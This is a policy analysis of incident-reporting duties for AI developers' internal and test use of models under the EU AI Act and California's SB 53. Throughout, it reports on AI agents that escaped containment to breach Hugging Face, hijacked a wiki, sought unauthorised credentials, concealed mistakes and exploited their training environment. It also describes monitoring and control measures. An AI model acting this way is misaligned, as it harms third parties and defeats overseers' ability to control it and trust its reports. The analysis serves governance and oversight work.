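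The filing date is also unknown, because Regnier declined to give it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls timing the whole question under a standard of "without undue delay". Timing matters here because Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew about the takeover weeks before the company acknowledged it. If the five-day deadline applied and OpenAI filed only after the researchers published, it was late. It may also have missed the fifteen-day deadline, depending on how many weeks it had known.

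Nobody has disclosed which duty OpenAI was responding to. Nothing suggests a death, an injury or a failure of critical infrastructure, and thousands of unwanted posts on a dormant site probably don't count as serious harm to property. The closest fit is a serious cybersecurity breach, because the agents took control of someone else's website against their instructions, which resembles a cyberattack. But they stole nothing and caused no harm that anyone has measured, so OpenAI had a reasonable argument that it owed no report. If it filed one anyway, it may have done so out of caution, so the filing would not show that the law required it.

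OpenAI did not file a report in a related case. Independent security researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May and looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. OpenAI responded that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. That is plausible, but a company that truly could not confirm an attack might also conclude that it had nothing to report.

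Outsiders revealed both cases. Benton (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, quotes Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, who wants the AI Office to get access to models and evaluate them itself "rather than rely on corporate self-reporting". Independent evaluation is more necessary for incidents in staff use, because there may be no affected website where researchers could find evidence.

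### The Hugging Face breach

GovAI and Euractiv both report that OpenAI did notify the EU of the Hugging Face breach, but whether it had to is disputed. The models escaped during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, so this incident also happened during testing.

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary by Küsters for the think tank Centre for European Policy, argues that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) excludes testing and Article 55(1)(c) is tied to market placement. On this view, OpenAI had no clear channel for reporting an internal test of an unreleased model. Küsters considers the gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release. Küsters thinks aviation handles this better, since independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations.

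Küsters's argument works well for the internal-only prototype that did most of the damage, and would be much harder to reject if the prototype had acted alone. It works less well for the breach as a whole, because the released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

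The exclusion in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, a limit that Küsters does not discuss. The Act defines this as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and verify that the system conforms to the rules. OpenAI meant to keep the Hugging Face evaluation inside a closed environment, so an escape probably does not turn it into a real-world test. The wiki agents come closer to one because OpenAI deliberately gave them access to the live web. But a benchmark run is an odd way to verify conformity, and OpenAI could fairly deny that this was its purpose.

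#### The argument from a failed risk assessment

Officials may be able to avoid the dispute over reporting by treating the summer's incidents as a failure of risk assessment. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as such a failure during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research.

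The likely legal basis is Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. The argument would start with Sol, because OpenAI was already that model's provider and had to consider what could go wrong when it tested the model with reduced safeguards. The models then broke into another company, so OpenAI had either not foreseen the risk or not controlled it. On this argument, the fault would lie in OpenAI's preparation, and the exclusion for testing would not excuse it.

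OpenAI's technical report strengthens this argument. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* recounts that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. OpenAI also accepted that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A regulator could treat both as signs of a risk that the company should have identified.

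But a careful company can misjudge a new danger, so a bad outcome does not prove a bad assessment. Article 2(8) is also a problem for the argument, because it excludes testing before market placement from the whole Act, not just from the reporting duty, and the assessment of a test is difficult to separate from the test itself. For the prototype, the Commission would have to rely on its broad view of the lifecycle, and OpenAI would answer that the lifecycle included no market placement because it never meant to release the model.

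Even if this argument succeeded, it might not settle whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The Commission could fine a company for assessing a risk badly without deciding whether Article 55(1)(c) applied to the resulting incident.

If the duty did apply, the Code gave OpenAI five days to report the breach. If those days ran from the monitoring alert of 27 June, the deadline was 2 July, a week before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI could argue, as in California, that nothing reportable had happened by the time of the alert. That argument would have been weaker if the rule covered near misses.

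### The AI Office's requests and the planned investigations

The AI Office's first requests for information, in late August 2026, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Constantin quotes two October speeches about the requests by Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise on enforcing the Act, that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed the subjects as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The last of these might include use by a developer's own staff, though it sounds more like monitoring of customers.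 The list does not include the timing or content of incident reports.

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concern the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' reporting, says the AI Office had first judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Stanciuc dates the requests to October, so it is unclear whether they are the August requests or a second round.

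The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported on 9 October that Virkkunen considered the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament whom Benton quotes, agrees that the existing powers are adequate but thinks the AI Office needs more staff and resources. Neither view addresses Küsters's objection, which concerns whether the rules apply to a test of an unreleased model.

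Formal investigations now seem close. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing proceedings against both companies, according to Stanciuc, and that these could open that month or in January. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company for supplying incomplete information in its replies, as well as for breaking the substantive rules.

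Both incidents arose in testing, so the investigations could clarify Article 2(8) and the duty to assess risk without deciding what a developer must report when its employees use a model for work. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

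## What do developers' own frameworks say about internal use?

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that a model can be dangerous while only their own staff use it. OpenAI calls this stage "internal deployment", and the procedure it described in November 2026 requires a model to pass a safety review first. But that requirement is not in the document OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53, so California would find it hard to enforce. OpenAI has also promised to tell the public quickly when its models misbehave, though it has promised regulators only what the law requires.

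### The documents and the four questions

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to serve as the framework that SB 53 requires. It is also the company's public summary of how it follows the EU's Code of Practice. It supplements OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older voluntary policy that sets capability thresholds for severe risks. In November, OpenAI added *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the company's safeguards at each stage from training to release.

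Anthropic also deals with SB 53's definitions in "separate compliance frameworks" rather than in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports. In the first, it said it expected to publish one every three to six months, and that the reports would assess its safeguards as well as its models' abilities.

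The table compares these two companies, which received the highest grades for safety frameworks among the nine developers reviewed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Question | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI's voluntary policies | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and risk reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does "deployment" include staff use? | In some passages | Yes, once staff use the model outside isolated research systems | Some thresholds apply to use inside the company, whether or not it releases the model |
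| Must a review come before staff get a model? | OpenAI may approve internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable | Yes, before the model leaves isolation | The plan for misaligned models relies on risk reports, not a review before access |
| Which capability thresholds apply to internal use? | Three tiers for loss of control, mostly exploratory | "Critical" capability, and probably "High" cyber capability | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research |
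| Does the developer promise to report incidents? | To authorities, when the law requires it and by the legal deadline | To the public, within 6 or 12 business days in simpler cases | Risk reports include noteworthy findings from internal monitoring |

### What OpenAI counts as internal deployment

OpenAI distinguishes research from internal deployment by whether the model is isolated. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November document, OpenAI staff train, test and use models in isolated environments during the research stage. Internal deployment begins when employees use a model outside that isolation, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk.

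OpenAI counts some real work as research. One of its examples of research that needs a larger set-up than customers get is a group of 10,000 agents that it assembled to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. If OpenAI's researchers wanted the answer, this was also internal use in the ordinary sense.

A model could therefore do valuable work for months before the review that precedes internal deployment. Putting the review at that point makes sense because an isolated agent has access to fewer things it could damage. But SB 53 has no exception for internal use in isolated systems, so OpenAI's term covers less than the state's.

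OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies its risk assessment to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 requires a framework to manage catastrophic risk from internal use and gives that risk as one example, but OpenAI's document seems to cover only that one.

If an employee used an internal model with weak safeguards to help design a biological weapon, that would be a catastrophic risk from internal use, even though the model had not circumvented anything. OpenAI's framework does offer some protection, since it also provides for screening staff, monitoring them for unusual activity and limiting who can access unreleased models. A court would start with the framework's wording, however, and the problem may lie more there than in OpenAI's practice.

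OpenAI also uses the word "deployed" inconsistently. In the passage on scope, deployment can be internal. In a later passage, OpenAI may approve a model with acceptable risk "for continued development and internal use" and may also deploy it, which suggests that internal use is not deployment. OpenAI promises to evaluate models "before deployment", so whether any model must be evaluated before staff get it depends on which meaning applies. Some must be under the first, but none under the second.

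### Reviews before staff access

The November procedure is much clearer. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, 日本時事新聞 reports. Before a model leaves isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily the company can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' work with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations.

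Once staff have access, OpenAI also runs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. Employees who use Codex must generally turn on an automatic reviewer, which refers actions that look risky back to them. OpenAI monitors all internal use of its frontier models, looking especially for a model that sends company data somewhere it should not go.

This partly addresses a criticism from July, when the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad staff use "rather than after". But the index's reviewers also wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that recommends safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, leaders can reject the group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. The November procedure allows the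 group to check decisions about each stage but does not require it to check every one. A review by people who cannot block access is still useful, but it depends on leaders being willing to accept a delay.

Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview is still the best-documented check of this kind. It was the company's first such review before giving staff wide access, so it was a response to a particular model rather than an established routine. A complete rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect the day staff began using the model, according to the policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026).

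A check before employees get access can also miss important failures. OpenAI discovered the failures of its paused long-running model only because employees were using it. Replaying old work sessions should help, since it brings tests closer to real use, but records of an earlier model's work may not contain the situations in which a more persistent model fails.

OpenAI would also like an even earlier check. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of training. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the framework for them.

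### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model under development reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". This development requirement therefore applies to an internal-only model, however "deployment" is defined.

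How the lower level applies to staff use is less clear. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that High capability in biology or chemistry triggers protection against misuse only for external deployment. For High cyber capability, it concludes that large-scale internal deployment probably also requires safeguards against misalignment, though the policy is not clear on this. If this reading is right, a small team could use a model with High cyber capability without those safeguards. The commentary also notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about Critical capabilities.

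OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After making that determination on 7 August 2026, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, not just during training and evaluation. It applied its strictest security rules to all work with the model and kept many tasks paused until they met those rules. These measures took effect before release, so the threshold limited OpenAI's internal use of Astra. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework to combine its safeguards for training and deployment.

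The Frontier Governance Framework instead divides loss-of-control risk into three tiers based on what a model can do. A tier 1 model reliably finishes well-defined tasks and deceives people only in narrow situations set up to provoke deception. A tier 2 model matches a human expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. A tier 3 model surpasses the best experts, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

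None of these tiers depends on release, so they suit internal use well. But OpenAI describes them as exploratory, except for risks from AI that improves itself, and does not attach specific safeguards to each tier. Finding that an internal model had reached tier 3 would not by itself require OpenAI to stop staff from using it.

Anthropic's thresholds are more explicit about which users they concern. For chemical and biological weapons, the main concern is that people will misuse the company's products or steal the model's weights. For misaligned AI, the main concern is use inside AI companies. The Responsible Scaling Policy sets the misalignment threshold at systems that people rely on heavily, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects that in the near term this will apply mostly to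 models used extensively within major AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

The other relevant threshold concerns automated research. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the usual rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. Staff could cause such acceleration with a model that is never released to customers.

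For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. For automated research, it plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for concerning behaviour by employees and other AI systems. For the industry, it recommends a stronger standard, under which even malicious employees with the most access, up to the chief executive, should get no significant help towards causing a catastrophe. Anthropic notes that internal tools may have fewer restrictions than its products, so employees are a real source of risk.

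But Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose influence. This worry is reasonable for training and selling models, but less persuasive for many controls on staff use, such as code review and limits on what a model can access, which a company can adopt without waiting for its rivals. For misaligned models, Anthropic plans to describe their abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its risk reports. It expects to meet the stricter standard but does not guarantee that it will.

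### What they promise to disclose

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework promises regulators little beyond what the law already requires. Staff investigate a possible safety incident and decide whether any law requires a report. If so, OpenAI reports to the appropriate authorities "within the required deadlines". The company's internal definition of an incident is broader than the legal one, so it should investigate many events it never has to report.

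For models already covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI also commits to updating its model report if it has reason to believe that its earlier judgment of acceptable risk no longer holds. This could happen after a serious incident, or because the company has built the model into its own systems in a way that materially increases risk. The second example could describe internal use, in which case the update would give the AI Office some information about a growing risk even if no incident had occurred.

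OpenAI's commitment to public disclosure is more ambitious. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee may flag suspected misbehaviour, which the safety and alignment teams then review. The company publishes a case within 6 business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, follow a slower schedule.

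OpenAI published six cases with this policy on 16 September 2026. The earliest dated from October 2025, about eleven months before, which is much longer than the new deadlines allow. Across the six cases, models concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they were not authorised to use, and uploaded files to public websites. At least two cases arose in training, not staff use. As Fried and Sabin describe them, none caused the kind of harm that most of the legal definitions require, so the policy covers events that regulators would probably never hear about otherwise.

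The deadlines are roughly comparable to the legal ones. Six business days is at least 8 calendar days, and twelve is at least 16, while SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery. But the slower track would probably have applied to the Hugging Face breach because it involved another company, so outsiders may wait longer to learn about the incidents that affect them most. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, though legal and security obligations can delay the details.

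By November, OpenAI had committed to investigating any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and to disclosing it where possible and appropriate. The commitment covers near misses, which the EU's legal definition leaves out. 日本時事新聞 adds that OpenAI looks for such cases itself instead of waiting for employees to flag them, and that the Safety Advisory Group decides if staff disagree about publication. But OpenAI still decides when disclosure is "possible and appropriate", and its commitment is to publish rather than to notify OES or the AI Office.

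A deadline for disclosure also depends on how quickly staff recognise a problem. In August, OpenAI described a rule for alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. On 20 September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot despite controls meant to keep it off the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating 3 minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. If the alert was of the most serious kind, that was about five times as long as the rule allowed.

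OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It would have saved little time in September if the delay was in deciding to give the order. That decision could also be delayed when staff use a model internally, because the person making it may be relying on the model's work.

Anthropic's risk reports are a slower form of disclosure. Under its plan for automated research, Anthropic publishes noteworthy findings from its internal logs, its tests of models' behaviour and its attempts to break its own safeguards. The reports come three to six months apart, so a failure in staff use could become public long after the company found it. But they are probably better at showing patterns across many small failures, because a notice covers only one event.

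Some people outside Anthropic's management can also examine the reports. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic. Employees can also report possible violations of the policy through channels that protect them against retaliation. Those channels are for policy violations, and a model could do something alarming without anyone at Anthropic having violated the policy.

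### The Midas Project's complaint

Under SB 53, a large developer can break the law by failing to follow its own framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies choose the rules but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through".

In September 2026, Johnston's group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards assigned the model a tier in any of the framework's four categories: cyber offence, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

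OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. The Midas Project responds that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI had been warning about that danger since its models broke into Hugging Face.

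The complaint is weaker on the missing tier numbers than on the missing assessment. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It could reasonably argue that it never promised to publish a number for every model. The framework plainly permits leaving out a number for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI says it is still developing a way to assess that risk.

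But in the same document, OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. It also says the results go into a model report, which it equates with the transparency report that SB 53 requires developers to publish. If a system card serves as that report, it should include at least a summary of the loss-of-control assessment. OpenAI's best answer is probably that the Preparedness Framework covers AI that improves itself, which the newer framework treats as one source of loss of control. That would cover only part of the category, since a model could deceive its developer or escape its restrictions without improving itself.

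The complaint concerns released models. A similar complaint about internal use would be much harder to bring, because no public document would show whether OpenAI had given staff an unreleased model without the promised approval. An employee would have to come forward, or the state would have to ask for the company's records.

A promise is easier to enforce under SB 53 if it appears in the framework the developer designated under that law. OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework, not its November account of stages and reviews. If OpenAI skipped the review before internal deployment that the November account describes, the state could not cite that as a breach of the framework. The state might still use the law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would have to show that OpenAI's description was misleading. A description that was true when published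 might not qualify just because staff later ignored the procedure. Promises that appear only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy could be hard to enforce for the same reason, because Anthropic uses separate compliance documents.

Companies can also change their commitments. OpenAI may amend its framework if it publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision is sensible when models change this fast. However, a developer that expects enforcement has a reason to make its legal framework vague and put specific commitments elsewhere. OpenAI's documents fit that pattern, although this does not prove enforcement was the motive.

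### What the Future of Life Institute found

For the Future of Life Institute's summer index, published in July 2026, seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face breach or the policies that OpenAI adopted afterwards.

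Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The reviewers concluded that even the more detailed frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold.

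The index credits Google DeepMind with adding internal deployment, misalignment and manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. This suggests that all three leading American developers now treat staff use as a risk to manage. But the reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment without its executives' agreement. If those executives also decide about internal use, a rule requiring a review would have the same weakness as OpenAI's.

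The Chinese developer Z.ai has no published framework and received a D- in that category, yet the reviewers found some meaningful measures for responding to incidents and reducing threats from internal deployment. A company can evidently have controls on staff use that it does not describe publicly. Regulators who judged Z.ai only by its published promises would underestimate its controls, but outsiders also have less to hold it to. The criticism of xAI is more serious, because the reviewers found no procedure that links crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment.

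The index includes reports of serious incidents and notifications to governments among ten indicators of information sharing. Anthropic received a B+ in that category, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-, and no other company scored above a D+. The grades also reflect things like whether companies publish the instructions they give their models, so they are weak evidence about incident reporting. The most relevant recommendation is for OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. For internal use, such a notice would reach officials while staff were still deciding how widely to use the model, even if nothing had gone wrong.

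## How strong is the case that internal use is a test phase?

The case for treating internal use as a test phase supports a lighter reporting duty, but not an exemption. A company controls which employees can use a model, and it learns a lot from watching them work. But employees are also relying on the model for real work during this time, and some effects of that work remain after the company withdraws the model. Worries about discouraging developers, exposing secrets and overloading regulators are good reasons to design reports carefully, but they apply almost as much to released models.

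A defender could make the argument in four premises:

1. Only known, trained employees come into contact with the model, and the developer can withdraw it at once.
2. Employees' use reveals faults that formal tests miss, so it is part of development.
3. If developers had to report those faults, they would look for fewer of them or stop writing them down.
4. Reports would expose trade secrets and bury regulators in trivial events.

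The defender concludes that the law should not regulate a model until its release. No company, trade group or lawyer seems to have made this whole argument in public, though several have defended parts of it, usually for a narrower purpose.

### Who is exposed, and what withdrawal can undo

The best evidence for the claim about control is OpenAI's account of its paused long-running model. OpenAI says that limited, monitored access let it catch the problem and withdraw the model. Several weeks after it began restoring access, it had seen no serious circumvention of its new safeguards. A developer would struggle to withdraw and restore a model this easily if thousands of businesses had built it into their products. Kwon and Casper describe similar reasoning for why companies accept weaker safeguards on internal models, which is that the company controls the environment and the users are employees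 rather than strangers. But OpenAI calls the use it paused "internal deployment", and it did not argue that regulators should treat that use as a test.

Withdrawing a model prevents further actions but often can't undo what the model has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the same model's public posting of benchmark results, but six later record-setting entries still cited it. One came from a competitor's model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which found the posting during an evaluation by the company Prime Intellect. The information was harmless and perhaps useful, but OpenAI could not have taken it back if it had been dangerous. A company also can't take back customer data that an internal agent leaks.

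Internal use also exposes people other than employees. Kwon and Casper's examples of internal use include systems that moderate content or analyse private data about customers' behaviour. Those customers have no training and may not know that the model exists. An employee can also misdirect a model, deliberately or through a badly written prompt. A model can also affect colleagues who have not chosen to use it. When OpenAI replayed earlier sessions with its new safeguards, the model still tried, without success, to reach other employees' machines.

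Developers sometimes try to isolate a model and fail. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). An employee using a model for work will often give it more access to live systems than a tester would.

Withdrawing a model "at once" also requires somebody to notice the problem and act. OpenAI's new monitor can pause a session, but the employee then decides whether to continue. This is a sensible way to handle false alarms, but it leaves the decision to someone who wants the work finished. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have shut down one model and are using another. Pandit thinks regulators' powers to stop such incidents from happening again matter more.

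Existing law makes an exemption based on control largely unnecessary. Most reporting duties in California and the EU apply only after harm has occurred. A developer that confines a model's effects to its own staff and reverses them in time will rarely have anything to report, so the exemption would matter mainly when control had failed. California's deception category can apply without harm, but even there, good containment is already relevant to whether the event materially increased catastrophic risk.

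### Learning from employees' use

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and the failures of its paused model support this. OpenAI built new tests from those failures and found that improving the model's performance on them made it safer in real use. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained them to remember better. This work is development in the ordinary sense of the word.

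But developers learn from released models too. OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment", in which it starts with limited access, studies what happens and then expands access. Customer use also reveals faults that tests missed, and developers use what they learn to improve the next model. If learning from an activity made it a test, a model with millions of users could still be in testing.

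Internal use is also informative because it differs from a test. Employees bring tasks that somebody needs done, and the work lasts as long as the task requires. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation conditions never perfectly match actual use. These differences are a good reason to watch internal use closely, but they weaken the claim that it is just another evaluation.

The lawyers who read the EU's research exemption broadly have been discussing tests, not staff use. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he also thought it a stretch to say that an agent's escape from its test environment meant the developer had put it into service. That is a reasonable reading of Article 2(8), which has no explicit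 exception for escapes. But in the incidents he was discussing, nobody was relying on the model for work. His remarks do not imply that an engineer is testing an unreleased model when code the model wrote goes into a live product.

Even if internal use counted as testing, a developer might still have duties when something went wrong. Bot Mutiny reports that an unnamed Commission official told Euronews the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase unless a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission reportedly compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison makes practical sense, but it is hard to find a basis for it in the wording of Article 2(8). It also does not fit well with the Commission's view, repeated to Soares, that duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply throughout a model's lifecycle. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije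 Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing.

Companies in other industries report on activities that are plainly tests, as drug companies do during trials. So a defender of the test-phase view has to show both that internal use is a test and that regulators do not need to know what happens during it.

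### When the same activity is both work and testing

Suppose an engineer uses an unreleased model to repair a live service, and a research team studies the session to improve the model. The session is both work and testing. Kwon and Casper consider this overlap a main reason the boundary between the two is hard to draw. A research exemption that is too narrow could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments, while one that is too broad lets companies avoid the rules by describing their operations as research.

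A rule could depend on the activity's primary purpose, as SB 53 does when a developer gives outsiders access. Applied to staff, this test would favour the developer, which could say it cared more about studying the session than about the repair. A rule that exempted only activities done solely for research, like the EU's exemption for scientific research, would cover the session once the engineer used the model for the repair. But it might also cover a researcher who kept one useful script from an experiment.

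Kwon and Casper suggest that legislators could look instead at whether the organisation relies on a system for consequential work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. The live repair would meet the first criterion. However, regulators would depend on the company's own description of the work. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it could cover harmless bulk work and miss a short, dangerous session.

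This problem is easier to solve for incident reporting than for duties that apply before anything goes wrong. After an incident, an investigator can check whether anybody relied on the output of a particular session or whether it affected anything outside the test. If the repair caused serious harm, that harm should be reported even though the research team was interested in the session.

A fault that appears by accident in daily work also differs from one that a test was built to elicit. Researchers who try to make a model deceive them can prepare for it, and they learn how the model behaves under pressure they designed. An employee who encounters the same deception while fixing a server is unprepared, and the company learns that the behaviour occurs without deliberate provocation. SB 53 reflects this difference by excluding evaluations from its deception category.

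### Whether reports would discourage developers from looking

The most serious objection is that a reporting duty would make models less safe. A developer decides how closely to monitor employees' sessions, how long to keep records and who reads them. Finding a fault helps the developer fix it, but having to report it also brings legal work, scrutiny and perhaps embarrassment. If these burdens are heavy enough, the developer may prefer to look less carefully for faults.

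The technology trade groups SIIA and CTA (2024) made a related argument when they asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, partly because they thought it would restrict red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. But that bill would have required safety protocols before training and imposed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first offence, so the objection doesn't apply as easily to a requirement to file a short confidential report.

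The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups came closer to this argument in a joint letter on SB 53, reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They argued that researchers experiment in unfamiliar settings where people may disagree about which actions create a risk. But they were objecting to the whistleblower rules and did not claim that incident reports would make developers stop looking for faults.

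A company's lawyers have some reason to fear that candid records are a liability. Arnold and Llerena observe that reporting is almost entirely voluntary and that companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that do not. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, a nonprofit sued it under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission also reportedly demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny.

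But these consequences followed public disclosures, and California says no SB 53 report on the breach was due. Exempting internal use from mandatory reporting would not stop anyone from suing or demanding records. A confidential report would probably add little to the legal risk a company's lawyers already see.

Some reporting rules discourage companies from looking for risks. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty applies only when a company assesses a risk, and no law sets minimum requirements for assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously. SB 53's internal-use summaries have this weakness. The incident rule has a milder version, since the deadline runs from discovery and a developer that monitors less will discover less. Legislators could weaken this incentive by requiring a minimum level of monitoring.

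Developers also have their own reasons to look for faults, because a model that misbehaves inside a company can damage that company's code and research. They are therefore most likely to be discouraged from looking for faults that would do them little harm but could harm other people. Companies are also least likely to disclose those faults voluntarily.

Competition may discourage candour even without a reporting law. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that without the bill, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The letter gives no data, and Anthropic already followed many of the required practices, so the law required less change from it than it might from a competitor. Still, the reasoning is plausible. If disclosure is burdensome and voluntary, a candid company bears the burden alone, whereas a mandatory rule also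 binds its competitors.

Nobody seems to have measured how strong either effect is. Bot Mutiny notes that the Commission's scientific advisers already worry about many incidents going unreported, so the current rules do not guarantee candour either. People who notice that a company has stopped recording faults may also lack protection if they speak up. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower provisions, so outside red-teamers and auditors are not covered, according to the committee.

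### Trade secrets and trivial reports

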